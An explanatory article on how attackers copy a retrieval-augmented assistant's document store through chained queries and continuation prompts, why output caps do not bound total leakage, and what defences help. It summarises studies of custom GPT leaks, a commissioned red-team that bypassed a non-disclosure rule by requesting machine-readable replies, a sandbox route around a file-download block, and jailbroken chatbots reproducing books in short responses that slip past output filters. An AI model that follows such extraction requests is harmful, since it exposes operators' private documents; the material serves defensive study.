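# Extracting a retrieval system's documents through chained queries and continuation prompts, and how to defend against it

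## Why a limit on each answer does not limit the total

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building an assistant on a large language model without retraining the model. The operator keeps a store of documents, called the knowledge base. For each question, a search component fetches the passages that look most relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Companies, hospitals and government departments use RAG so that staff or customers can ask about medical records, financial data or internal papers that no public model contains.

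A retrieval system also gives users a way to copy its document store. Any passage that the search component fetches can end up in an answer, and a user who asks enough questions can piece the documents back together from the answers. Researchers call this data extraction or knowledge extraction. Many assistants limit the length of each answer, which slows the copying but cannot stop it because of the way the system puts an answer together. An operator might still mistake a limit of, for example, a few hundred tokens (the word pieces in which a model reads and writes) for a safeguard against copying the whole store.

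### From stored document to truncated answer

Imagine a boiler manufacturer whose support assistant draws on the firm's internal repair notes. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the notes into chunks, the passages that the system will later fetch whole. Suppose that this yields 1,000 chunks of 300 tokens each. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words, so a chunk is a long paragraph and the whole store runs to some 200,000 words. (Some operators skip the cutting and store each record whole, or break documents down into linked facts, but chunks are the common case.)

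An embedding model then converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects receive similar vectors. When a technician types a question about a fault code that appears after a power cut, the model converts the question into a vector too. The retriever then returns the k chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, a method called top-k retrieval. With k set to 4, it might return two passages on the fault code, one on resetting the control board, and a less useful one on the power supply of an older boiler.

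The system then usually joins the operator's standing instructions, the fetched chunks and the user's question into a single prompt, as *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes. In the boiler example, the chunks account for 1,200 of the prompt's tokens. The model writes its answer one token at a time and stops when the answer is complete or when it reaches the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the system may return in one response. If the cap is 100 tokens and the answer needs 250, the text breaks off, quite possibly mid-sentence.

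Truncation happens at the end of this process, when the retriever has already fetched four complete chunks and the prompt contains all 1,200 tokens of them. Answering a question also removes nothing from the store, so the retriever searches all of it again for the next question.

### Why operators set a cap

The most obvious reason to limit the length of each answer is cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's specification page, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* shows the same five-to-one ratio for each of Anthropic's latest models. Short answers also arrive sooner, because the model generates text token by token, and most people who ask about a fault code don't want a long answer. *GRAD* (2025), a study of how to choose worked examples for reasoning problems, limited the final output to 256 tokens, partly to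 prevent needless token use, and noted that outputs in its data averaged around 150. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a RAG system that answers questions about patients' health records. Its developers tried caps of 100, 200 and 300 tokens and chose 200 because it gave the best balance between factual accuracy and relevance.

A low cap on answer length can also make answers worse. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment that held retrieval constant at 20 passages and set the cap at 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. The F1 score, which here measures overlap with a reference answer, was 0.259 at 500 tokens and 0.394 at 1,000, and higher caps brought no further gain. The test used only 50 queries per system, so the small differences among the higher settings mean little, but the drop at 500 is large. An operator who lowers the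 cap in the hope of leaking less may therefore give honest users worse answers.

If an assistant on a current model cuts its answers off at 100 or 400 tokens, its operator chose that limit, because the models themselves now allow much longer answers. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash* gives a default maximum of 8,192 output tokens for that older model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 stopped at 32,000. The latest models in Anthropic's list all allow 128,000, as does GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini models* lists 65,536 for Gemini 3 Pro, and AI Toolbox (2026), a seller of browser extensions for chatbots, reports the same figure as the default for the Gemini 4 models. Even the smallest of these limits is several times the 1,200 tokens that the boiler assistant fetches for a question, and the largest is about a hundred times that amount.

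(A standing instruction to keep answers brief is a different thing from a cap. The model may overshoot it, and a user may persuade the model to set it aside, whereas the cap operates on the token count regardless of what anyone has typed.)

### What the attacker can see and do

Research on extraction mostly assumes a weak attacker. He and colleagues assume an ordinary end user, who can submit any text and read the response but cannot add documents to the store, alter the operator's instructions or interfere with retrieval, and does not know which language model or embedding model the system uses. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *SNAPRAG* and note that the user therefore sees the response but never the retrieved chunks themselves. Since the attacker does not know the size of the store either, they cannot tell whether they have extracted a tenth of it or nine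 tenths. Some earlier studies assumed an attacker with partial knowledge of the documents or access to the embedding model. Attacks that work under the weaker assumption ought to worry operators more, because anyone with an account can attempt them.

Each query from this attacker has to make the retriever return passages that have not yet been extracted and make the model reproduce them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats an attacking query as two pieces of text joined together, one that steers the search and one that instructs the model. An output cap limits how much the second piece can obtain at a time but does not affect the first.

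### Continuing and chaining

There are two ways round that limit, and they draw on different parts of the system.

A continuation prompt is a follow-up message that asks the model to resume where it stopped. It reveals more of what the retriever has already fetched. In the boiler example, a first answer of 100 tokens leaves up to 1,100 tokens of repair notes undisclosed, and eleven continuations could in principle reveal them. People often use continuation prompts for harmless reasons, so a defender cannot treat a request to go on as a sign of bad intent. *Assessing the quality of information extraction* (2024), a paper on extracting structured data from long texts, gets around the output limit by calling the model repeatedly in a single thread with an instruction to carry on. This recovers more of the data and produces fewer duplicates, since the thread contains everything found so far.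 AI Toolbox similarly advises its readers to ask for long outputs in sections and join them together.

Continuation prompts stop being useful, however, once the model has reproduced the four chunks, because any further output can only be repetition or fabrication. Whether they work also depends on how the operator has built the conversation. Some systems keep the fetched chunks in the prompt from one turn to the next. Others run a new search for every message, and a bare request to continue gives that search very little to match, so the next response may draw on different passages. The model's context window (the total input and output it can process at once) also limits the length of a thread, but current models have windows of about a million tokens, so this would rarely hinder someone copying a store of 300,000 tokens.

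In query chaining, the attacker asks many separate questions and combines the answers. Each question triggers a new retrieval, so it can fetch chunks that no earlier question reached. Qi and colleagues define the attack as a series of queries over T rounds, with the pooled answers as the result; a single-query attack is the case where T equals 1. In adaptive chaining, the attacker bases each new query on what earlier answers revealed.

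Chained queries and continuation prompts can be used together. A question retrieves four chunks, continuation prompts draw out the rest of their text, and the next question retrieves four more. Under a tight cap, chaining alone is inefficient because each new question tends to yield the opening lines of whichever chunk the model reproduces first. Blocking continuation would therefore help, but only partly, since a user who has read the first third of a repair note can ask a sensible new question about what comes next in the procedure.

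### The arithmetic

Let the store hold N tokens, let the retriever fetch k chunks of c tokens for each query, and let the output cap be L tokens. One response can reproduce no more than the model has received, which is kc tokens, and no more than the cap allows, which is L. It therefore reveals at most min(L, kc) tokens of the store, the smaller of the two, and copying the whole store word for word takes at least

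N / min(L, kc)

responses. If only a fraction f of the text in each response is new, the figure rises to N / (f × min(L, kc)).

For the boiler firm N is 300,000 and kc is 1,200. A cap above 1,200 tokens does not bind at all.

| Output cap (L) | Most that one response reveals | Fewest responses, all text new | Responses if half the text is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tokens or more | 1,200 tokens | 250 | 500 |
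| 400 tokens | 400 tokens | 750 | 1,500 |
| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Cutting the cap from 1,200 tokens to 100 means an attacker must send twelve times as many messages. That helps, and it may be enough against someone typing by hand, but a script can send 3,000 messages almost as easily as 250. The lower cap also makes a full extraction more expensive to serve. At the GPT-6 Astra prices above, 250 responses of 1,200 tokens cost $3 for reading the chunks and $15 for writing them out. With a cap of 100 tokens, the output still costs $15, but the model reads 1,200 tokens of chunks for each of 3,000 responses, which costs $36. (These figures leave out the standing instructions, the questions, the lengthening conversation and any discount for repeated input.) On a free or flat-rate assistant the operator pays that bill, so a cap adopted to save money raises the operator's cost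 of a full extraction from $18 to $51.

These counts are minimums, and real attacks need many more queries, mainly because f is small and shrinks as the copying proceeds. If every query fetched four chunks at random, 250 queries would find about 63% of the 1,000 chunks, because the other fetches would be repeats, and seeing every chunk at least once would take roughly 1,900 queries. Actual retrieval is less even than a random draw. He et al. measure attacks at what they call the theoretical minimum number of queries, which is the size of the store divided by the number of documents fetched per query, the uncapped version of the sum above. On systems without special defences, their own attack had recovered between 25.5% and 30.4% of the documents at that point, depending on the language model. Over complete runs f is lower still, at around a tenth on the figures Coşğun et al. give for their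 attack.

### Word for word or in substance

The formula counts copied words, but an attacker may not need them. Verbatim extraction means recovering the stored text exactly or nearly so, and studies set different thresholds for a near match. He et al. accept a document if turning the extracted version into the original takes edits amounting to no more than a tenth of its length. Coşğun et al. use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They count a chunk as recovered if it scores above 0.5, a much more lenient threshold.

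Semantic recovery means obtaining the content in whatever wording the assistant uses. An attack can recover much of a store's content this way while scoring close to zero on a test of copying. Coşğun and colleagues ran an earlier attack, RAGCrawler, which gathers information from natural-language answers and does not ask for the source text. After 1,000 queries, it had recovered at most 1.0% of the chunks by the ROUGE-L test on any of five target systems. Yet the retriever had fetched between 38.4% and 84.1% of the chunks while producing answers that the attack counted as useful. The second measure overstates what leaked, since an answer may draw on only one sentence of a chunk.

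An output cap is less of an obstacle to an attacker who wants the information in a document rather than its exact text. A 100-token answer can hold only a third of a 300-token chunk copied word for word, but it may be enough to state the fault, its cause and the remedy. The figure of 3,000 responses applies to someone who wants the repair manual itself, for instance to republish it. A competitor who wants to know how the firm fixes its boilers might need far fewer, and no formula of this kind gives a lower bound for that case.

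### What the evidence covers

A search found no experiments that vary the output cap as a defence against extraction. Experiments that vary it for other reasons, such as those with health-record questions and with caps of 500 to 4,000 tokens, measure answer quality and include no attacker. Tests of defences do not vary the cap. Qi and colleagues compare four defences: a minimum similarity for fetched passages, an instruction against disclosure, an instruction to summarise, and a classifier that rejects suspicious queries. The half a dozen measures that He and colleagues try do not include an output cap. The case against relying on a cap therefore rests on the arithmetic and on related results, which are weaker evidence than a direct test, although the arithmetic assumes very little.

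The closest result concerns kc, the other term in min(L, kc). He and colleagues varied k, the number of documents fetched, from 5 to 20, on a store of 1,000 documents with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. Fetching fewer documents reduces the most that one response can reveal, much as a lower cap does. At the theoretical minimum number of queries, the attack recovered about 30% of the store whatever the value of k. That minimum is 50 queries when k is 20 and 200 when k is 5, so the attacker needed four times as many queries to recover about the same share. They add that a lower k also makes the assistant's answers less accurate. A lower cap would probably have similar effects, though it could also cut a chunk in two, and the attacker would then have to recover the halves separately and match them up.

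### Where a bound on the total comes from

An attacker obtains at most R × min(L, kc) tokens over R responses. The cap L limits the second factor but not R. If nothing else limits R, the total is bounded only by the size of the store, and lowering L just makes the copying take longer.

An operator who limits both the length and the number of responses can work out those limits from the loss it would tolerate. Suppose the boiler firm would accept the copying of a tenth of its notes, or 30,000 tokens. That allows 75 responses in total at a cap of 400 tokens, or 300 at a cap of 100. The lower cap is useful here because it lets an honest user ask four times as many questions within the same allowance. But the allowance has to cover the whole period in which the notes are worth stealing. With a limit of 50 responses a day at 100 tokens each, one user can copy all 300,000 tokens in 60 days.

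The model provider's limits will not cap the total that one person can extract. OpenAI allows customers on the lowest of its listed tiers 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra. The 3,000 responses needed under the 100-token cap, with their inputs, would fit within about four minutes of that allowance. Those limits also apply to the operator's whole account rather than to each person using the assistant, so the operator has to track each person's total. Counting by user account is the obvious start, but ten accounts that pool their answers would cut the 60 days to six.

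## Deployed assistants copied by repeated questions: custom GPTs in 2024 and a support assistant in 2026

The arithmetic of extraction does not determine how much stored text a real assistant puts into one answer, or how much of that text is new to the attacker. The first large measurements of both on a commercial product came from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could tailor to a purpose. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023. A builder wrote the instructions, uploaded up to 20 files for the GPT to search, and could then publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store for strangers to use. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives textbooks and medical records as examples of uploaded files. Publishers soon complained that some of the textbooks were under copyright.

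### Twenty-five GPTs from the store

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, attacked the March 2024 versions of 25 custom GPTs. (This Harvard-led group is separate from Qi, Sahu and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 benchmark.) Eight dealt with cyber security, seven with law, five with finance, three with medicine and two with religion. To imitate an attacker who knew nothing about the uploaded files, the researchers asked each GPT to suggest questions about its field, then used those questions to steer its search of the files. A plain request to copy out the fetched passages had worked well on open models, but the GPTs refused it or returned nothing. A more elaborate request that addressed the GPT's file-search tool directly succeeded.

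All 25 GPTs leaked stored text, 17 after one query and the other eight after two. Queries yielded about 750 words on average. That is roughly 940 to 1,250 tokens by Google's rule of thumb, so a 400-token cap would have cut the average answer to between 240 and 320 words.

An attack counted as successful if it extracted some stored text, which is much less than copying the whole store. The sample is also small. If one GPT in ten could resist the attack, all 25 attacks would still succeed about 7% of the time. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the success rate from 100% to "near-perfect" in the abstract of the version later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, although the results section still reports 25 out of 25.

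### A fixed list of 100 questions

The researchers then tried to reconstruct two long texts. One was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* (77,000 words), from a public GPT whose leaked instructions showed that it held all seven novels in the series. The other was a collection of 1,165 Wikipedia articles (1,569,000 words) that they uploaded to a GPT of their own. They chose articles created after 1 November 2023 so that the model would probably not know the text from its training.

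In both cases, the researchers asked the GPT to write 100 questions that covered either each chapter of the book or most of the GPT's knowledge, and sent one extraction query for each question. They then removed duplicate chunks, joined the rest and compared the length of the result with that of the original.

This is the simplest, non-adaptive form of query chaining. The attacker decides on all the questions in advance and sends them regardless of what earlier answers reveal. The attacker needs no further skill after finding a first request that works, and a script can run the method unattended.

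| | First Harry Potter book | Wikipedia collection |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 77,000 words | 1,569,000 words |
| Share recovered after 100 questions | 41.73% | 3.22% |
| Words recovered | about 32,100 | about 50,500 |
| New words per query | about 321 | about 505 |

The attack extracted a far larger percentage of the book than of the Wikipedia store, but it extracted over 50% more words from the Wikipedia store. Coverage is the amount of text extracted divided by the size of the store, so an operator with a very large store can lose a lot of text even when coverage is low. Losing 50,000 words of client advice would be serious for a law firm, even if they made up only 3% of its files.

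### Why each query brought in less than it could

Part of the difference between 321 and 505 comes from overlap. Qi and colleagues found that some queries retrieved overlapping chunks, and repeated text takes up space in the answer but gives the attacker nothing new. Different questions can easily retrieve the same passage, and this happens sooner when the store is smaller. For example, a question about the Sorting Hat and one about how Harry came to join Gryffindor would probably both retrieve the scene in which the hat assigns him to that house.

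Chunks can also share text by design. In the systems the researchers built from open models, each chunk was 256 tokens long and overlapped its neighbour by 128. Operators often split documents this way so that a sentence cut off at the edge of one chunk appears whole in the next. An attacker who has already copied one chunk therefore gets only half a chunk of new text from its neighbour.

A rough estimate of the expected coverage assumes that each of the 100 answers contained 750 words drawn at random from the text under attack, or 75,000 words in all. Coverage would then be about 1 − e^(−x), where x is 75,000 divided by the number of words in that text. This gives 62% for the book (x = 0.97) and 4.7% for the Wikipedia collection (x = 0.048). The actual results were about a third below both estimates.

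That comparison is only illustrative, because the 750-word average comes from the 25 other GPTs, and answers from these two may have been longer or shorter. The book's figure also leaves out some leaked text. The GPT held seven novels and printed the fetched chunks in order, so the researchers collected only the first part of each output and discarded anything from the later books. The shortfall therefore has at least three possible causes (questions that cluster on the same passages, shorter answers, and discarded text), and the published figures are not enough to separate them.

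The score compares lengths and does not check each word. But in the example the researchers print, the GPT's output follows the book almost exactly, differing mainly in punctuation and the line numbers that the search tool had added.

The model may also have filled in Harry Potter passages from memory if it saw the novels in training. The researchers examined this with three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. ROUGE-L, which measures word-for-word copying on a scale of 0 to 100, was on average 9.42 points higher when the store held the Harry Potter books than when it held recent Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia result is therefore the better guide to private documents, which the model will not have seen before. The Wikipedia GPT was also harder to copy because the researchers assumed that the attacker knew nothing about its contents, but knew roughly what the Harry Potter GPT contained.

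The experiment ended at 100 questions because OpenAI's daily usage limit on GPTs was low. That limit slowed the researchers more than answer length did. At 505 new words per query, extracting the full Wikipedia collection would have taken at least 3,100 queries, and in practice more. Shen and colleagues later tested GPTs through ordinary paid accounts, each of which could send 40 prompts every three hours. At that rate, 3,100 queries would take nearly ten days with one account, or two and a half days with the four accounts they had.

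### How much one answer can give up

Qi and colleagues used systems they could control to study what determines how much stored text a single answer reveals. They gave Mistral-Instruct-7b, a small open model, the same Wikipedia collection as its store. They queried it with 230 old questions from a public question set, most of them unlikely to match the recent articles. The mismatch did not protect the store, because a retriever returns the closest chunks it has even when none of them is close.

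The researchers fetched one, two, four or eight chunks per query and tried six chunk lengths with each, so the total amount of fetched text, kc, ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They counted how many characters of it reappeared in the answer as unbroken runs. This count rose with chunk length at every number of chunks and with the number of chunks at every length, so answers contained more copied text as kc increased.

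The amount of text the model copies does not depend on kc alone. One chunk of 4,096 tokens and eight chunks of 512 contain the same amount of text, and the formula min(L, kc) treats them alike, but in the experiment the model copied significantly more from the single long chunk. Qi and colleagues attribute this to coherence, reasoning that a continuous passage is easier to copy than a series of fragments. They also noticed that when a chunk broke off in the middle of a sentence, the model tended to invent a continuation instead of moving on to the next chunk. When they tested this by cutting the documents only at the ends of sentences, the model copied more in all four settings they compared.

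How close an answer comes to the ceiling of min(L, kc) therefore depends on how the operator has divided the documents. One answer would probably reveal less text from the boiler firm's four chunks of 300 tokens than from a single chunk of 1,200. This helps the operator only modestly. Clean divisions probably make the passages more useful to honest users too, and an invented ending is a fault in an answer for any user. Smaller portions also only slow the copying, as He and colleagues' test of different values of k suggests.

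The choice of model also affects how much text is copied. Qi and colleagues compared ten open models, with one 256-token chunk in the prompt and a cap of 512 tokens on the answer, more than enough to copy the whole chunk. ROUGE-L between the chunk and the answer was 80 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 90 for the largest, and 99 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-Chat-72b. The best score rose with each size class, though one mid-sized model, SOLAR, scored only 46. Training a model to follow instructions made a larger difference than size. In four pairs of models, the version with that training scored 66 points higher on average than the version without it.

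These models all date from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are not reliable estimates for a current assistant. Newer models follow instructions better, which would help an attacker, but developers have also trained them to recognise and refuse hostile requests. The GPTs already showed both behaviours in March 2024, when they refused the plain request and then carried out the elaborate one in full. The paper also tests two mitigations on an open model, and they reduced the copying but did not stop it.

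### Custom GPTs since then

Shen and colleagues studied custom GPTs as web applications as well as language models. They collected the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs in July 2024 and found that 154,870 (23.79%) had files attached. They found five ways that information about those files reached outsiders: the public description, the messages that set up a conversation, the messages from the file-search tool, the sandbox where a GPT could run code, and the GPT's answers.

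Two of these routes bypass any limit on answer length. When a GPT searched its files, OpenAI's server sent the full contents of the retrieved file to the user's browser. The chat window did not display this text, but anyone monitoring the browser's network traffic could read it. This leaked 55.3% of the files attached to the GPTs that the researchers tested. The search appeared to take the smallest files first and stop at a total of about 100,000 tokens, so large files were less likely to leak.

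The code sandbox, a built-in tool for running code, was a worse weakness. OpenAI had blocked ordinary users from downloading a builder's files, but the researchers used the sandbox to get around the block. In a random sample of 450 GPTs with files, 296 had the tool switched on, and the researchers obtained original files from 284 of those (95.95%). They obtained none from the 154 GPTs without the tool. Of the twelve GPTs that had the tool but did not leak original files, six had a configuration fault and six had instructions from their builders not to disclose files. The file contents of the last six were still accessible through the search messages. The team reported its findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them.

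The 100-question attack took tens of thousands of words from the GPTs' answers, but a builder who had prevented it would still have exposed whole files by another route. An operator who counts only the words in the answers will miss text that leaves this way.

In one respect, a GPT's answers were the least reliable route to its files. Earlier studies had often counted a GPT's list of its own file names as proof of a leak. Shen and colleagues checked such lists against the names in the server's messages and found them 84% accurate when the code tool was on and 65% accurate when it was off. Some GPTs named only a few of their files, and others made names up. Passages of text pose the same problem for an attacker who has no original to compare them with.

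OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans and encourages builders to consider plugins as replacements, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. A user quoting OpenAI's help pages in the forum thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026) notes that owners of personal accounts could no longer create or publish new GPTs by August 2026. For the affected business workspaces, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 26 October 2026 as the end of new creation and 11 December as the standard retirement date, with some deferrals to February 2027. Existing GPTs continue to work until their retirement date. Plugins also combine instructions with reference files, so a builder who moves to one will have to check again who can read those files.

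### A support assistant in 2026

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how staff at the security company Quarkslab attacked a customer-support assistant at its owner's request. The assistant was more complicated than a custom GPT. A router passed each message to one of several specialised agents, which could call tools and search internal documents, and a separate classifier screened for unsafe content. The developers had built the assistant with LangChain, a widely used open-source framework, and had written a rule against disclosure into its standing instructions.

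That rule held for a long time, and the first 129 of the team's more than two hundred attempts failed. All 129 tried to make the assistant say something about itself. Some attached the question to a legitimate enquiry, some disguised the wording, and others supplied forged records of the assistant's internal workings.

The team then stopped asking about the assistant and began specifying the format of its replies. The first such attempt also failed. The next, number 131, asked for a machine-readable reply, and the assistant returned the raw material behind its answer instead of the usual prose. This material included the tools' inputs, the classifier's verdicts and retrieved documents, some of which were procedures intended only for support staff. The assistant never revealed its standing instructions.

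From then on, El Yadini reports, "a small script was enough to harvest the knowledge base subject by subject". This is query chaining, much like the 100 questions put to the Harry Potter GPT. While searching for a weakness, the team had used PyRIT, an open-source tool that automatically sends and repeats test prompts. Once the team had found a weakness, it considered other scanners unnecessary.

El Yadini's explanation is that a rule in the standing instructions checks the question but not the answer. The 129 failed attempts fit that explanation. They showed that the assistant recognised questions about itself, but they were little evidence that it would protect its documents from someone who asked about a customer's claim and wanted the reply laid out differently. A tester who stopped after a hundred refusals would have judged the system safe.

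The published evidence for this case is thinner than for the GPTs. Quarkslab does not name the customer, and its team never learned which language model the assistant used. The target was a pre-production system, which may have lacked the usage limits and monitoring of a live service. To protect the customer, El Yadini demonstrates the weakness on a laboratory reconstruction, a fictional health insurer's assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and has four invented procedures in its knowledge base. He says the reconstruction is simpler than the real target and does not reproduce the engagement's success rates, which he does not report. The case therefore has no figure to compare with the 321 and 505 words per query, and the reconstruction cannot provide a useful one because a few questions would extract all four documents. Quarkslab also sells this kind of testing and chose which engagement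 to write about, so the case does not show how common the weakness is.

According to the account, the team needed 130 failed attempts to find a request that worked, and then only a short script to exploit it. Researchers usually report the average yield per query, which covers only the second stage. The first stage may take most of an attacker's queries against a small store, but it hardly matters against a large one. Adding 130 failed queries to the 3,100 that the Wikipedia collection required would raise the total by about 4%. The failures were also the most conspicuous part of the attack, but each looked like an isolated refusal unless someone was counting refusals per user.

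## Repeated requests to continue: whole books recovered from chatbots

The attacks on custom GPTs and on Quarkslab's target used a new question for each new passage. An attacker can instead keep asking the model to continue. In the longest published test of this method, researchers got four commercial language models to reproduce books memorised during training. They ran the test in August and September 2025 and published the results in January 2026. None of the text came from retrieval, so the amounts recovered are a poor guide to how much a RAG assistant would leak. But the attack used a long series of continuation prompts, each answered under a length limit, and some of what the researchers learned about such limits also applies to RAG.

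### How the loop worked

The researchers chose 13 books, mostly ones that Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. They gave each commercial model a short opening passage and asked it to continue. If the reply scored at least 0.6 out of 1 for similarity to the next lines of the book, they repeatedly asked the model to continue without supplying any more of the text. A run ended when the model refused, produced a closing phrase such as "The End" or reached a fixed limit on requests, or occasionally when a server error cut it short. The researchers then joined the responses in order and compared the result with the book.

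The opening test screened out books whose opening passages a model could not continue. One of the 13 books failed with all four models, as did a control novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening passages when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers jailbroke them, meaning they bypassed the models' safety training.

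### What counted as copied

The researchers scored each run by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that reappear in the output in long, almost exact passages and in the right order. A program first finds the longest run of words that the book and the output have in common, then repeats the search in the text on either side. This gives an ordered list of identical blocks. A changed comma or a dropped word can split one copied passage into several blocks, so the program joins neighbouring blocks with no more than two words between them and discards any result under 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100. If m is the number of matching words in the surviving blocks and B is the number of words in the book, then

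near-verbatim recall = m / B

Words in the gaps, repeats and passages in the wrong order do not count towards m. Studies of memorised text often accept matches of about 38 words, so a minimum of 100 words is strict. A model that copied a book in 90-word pieces, with a few sentences of its own between them, would score zero.

Anyone who applies this measure to a RAG assistant has to join the responses before scoring them. A response capped at 100 tokens holds at most about 80 words, so scoring each one separately would always give a recall of zero, even if the assistant copied the text exactly.

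### One book nearly complete, most others barely started

The first Harry Potter book gave the most striking results:

| Model | Response limit (tokens) | Requests to continue | Near-verbatim recall | Longest copied block (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (jailbroken) | 250 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,000 | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 500 | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
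| GPT-4.1 (jailbroken) | 500 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but its refusals were inconsistent. In a further experiment that started afresh at each chapter, it sometimes complied with a request it had just refused, and the researchers recovered more text.

The published figures contain two inconsistencies. The word counts in the paper's appendix give slightly lower recall than reported for all four models (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%). The Grok 3 run also cannot have had the stated limit of 500 tokens per response, because 52 responses of that length would hold at most about 21,000 words, and the researchers matched nearly 57,000. The Claude figures are consistent with that model's stated limit, so they are the best guide to how the loop behaves when response length is capped.

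Claude's responses averaged about 245 tokens of the 250 allowed, and about 97% of their words matched the book. Each continuation begins where the last response stopped, so it avoids the overlap between answers that slowed the 100-question attack. At Claude's rate of about 1.5 tokens per word, the whole book is about 124,000 tokens, or 495 responses of 250 tokens. Claude produced nearly all of it in 480. As long as there is text left to continue, an attacker can extract it in almost the fewest responses theoretically possible.

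Most runs recovered far less text. The appendix lists 45 combinations of model and book, and recall was below 10% in 34 of them. It was above 50% in only seven, five of them with Claude. By the headline figures, Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books but only 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Grok 3 generated 251,000 words in response to the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, of which 3,749 counted as copied. The rest often used the book's characters and plot but not its wording. These figures are higher than a typical run would give, because the researchers mostly report the best run they observed for each combination.

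Low recall in these runs was mainly due to gaps in what the models had memorised. A RAG assistant doesn't depend on memory because it can copy the passages from its prompt. A continuation loop should therefore work more reliably on fetched text than on a partly memorised novel, though there is much less text to extract. The boiler firm's four chunks would run out after twelve responses of 100 tokens, and the model might then keep writing anyway, as Grok did.

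### The price of a long thread

The Claude run on Harry Potter cost about $120, nearly all of it for reading. At each request the model reads the entire conversation again, so the first few responses are cheap and the last few are not. If N tokens of text come out in responses of L tokens, the model reads roughly

N² / (2L)

tokens along the way. With N at 118,000 and L at 250, that is about 28 million. The actual total was 29 million, against 118,000 tokens of output.

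Halving the cap on response length doubles the text the model has to read, which was a real deterrent in a 480-step conversation. It is a much weaker deterrent against a RAG attacker, who can start a new thread as soon as the fetched chunks run out. At twelve responses per thread, each conversation stays too short for the squared term to matter much.

### What has changed since

The figures come from tests in late summer 2025 of four models that are now well behind current ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired from the company's own platforms on 19 February 2026. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero in every run, and Anthropic removed that setting from the latest version of its programming interface in October 2026. The Claude result can therefore no longer be repeated on Anthropic's service, and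 a test of a newer Claude model would need a different set-up.

### How short responses get past a filter

In early runs on Harry Potter, the researchers let the jailbroken Claude model write up to 1,000 tokens per response, and some responses ended in refusals. After they lowered the limit to 250 tokens, the model stopped refusing. They chose a separate limit for each model. They describe short responses as important for getting past output filters, the checks that providers run on text before it reaches the user.

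This was a by-product of setting up the experiment, and the researchers do not report how often each length led to a refusal. An outsider cannot tell whether a separate filter or the model itself stopped the longer responses. Of the three limits they tried with Gemini (1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens), 2,000 gave the highest recall, so shorter was not always better.

Still, short responses would help an attacker get past a filter that looks for copied text. Such a filter has to ignore short matches, or it would block every answer that quotes a part number. Suppose the boiler firm blocks any response that reproduces more than 150 words in a row from its repair notes. With a cap of 400 tokens, a response has room for a whole chunk, which will probably trigger the filter. If the firm lowers the cap to 100 tokens, no response can exceed 80 words, so the filter will never act again. The logs would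 show no fault, and the number of blocked responses would fall to zero, which could easily be mistaken for success.

Raising the cap again would not help, because an attacker can get the same effect under a generous cap by asking for a little at a time. The firm could lower the filter's threshold along with the cap, but this could block legitimate answers that quote two sentences of a procedure. A filter that checks all the output a user has received avoids that trade-off.

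### Whether the fetched text is still there

A memorised book stays available to the model for as long as anyone wants to continue it. Fetched text may not. Whether a request to go on can reach it depends on what the assistant's software does with the chunks after the first answer. There are three common designs:

| Design | What the model has when a user asks it to go on | Effect on continuation |
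|---|---|---|
| Fetched text stays in the conversation history | The same chunks and the answer so far | Works, without a new search |
| New search on the latest message alone | The answer so far and whichever chunks lie closest to a bare request | Unreliable, unless the user names the subject again |
| New search on a rewritten query | Usually the same chunks, found again | Usually works, and each step leaves a search in the log |

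The effects in the last column follow from how the designs work. They are not the results of attacks on each one.

**Fetched text stays in the history.** The app in LangChain's tutorial *Build a Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) App*, which uses the same framework as Quarkslab's target, stores each batch of fetched passages as a message in the conversation, alongside the user's questions and the model's replies. When a new message arrives, the model processes the whole conversation and either searches again or answers directly. A request to continue rarely requires a new search, so the model can answer it from the passages it already has.

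In the tutorial's code, a reply without a search comes from a step where the model receives every stored passage and has no instruction about length, though an output cap would still apply. If the model does search, a later step writes the answer, and that step receives only the newest passages and an instruction to use three sentences at most. A defender who checked only the later step would wrongly conclude that old passages always drop out and that answers always stay short.

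This design is the most exposed of the three. One search followed by eleven continuations looks like a single retrieval in the logs. An operator who counts chunks should therefore count all four as fully disclosed once the retriever fetches them, whatever the first answer contained.

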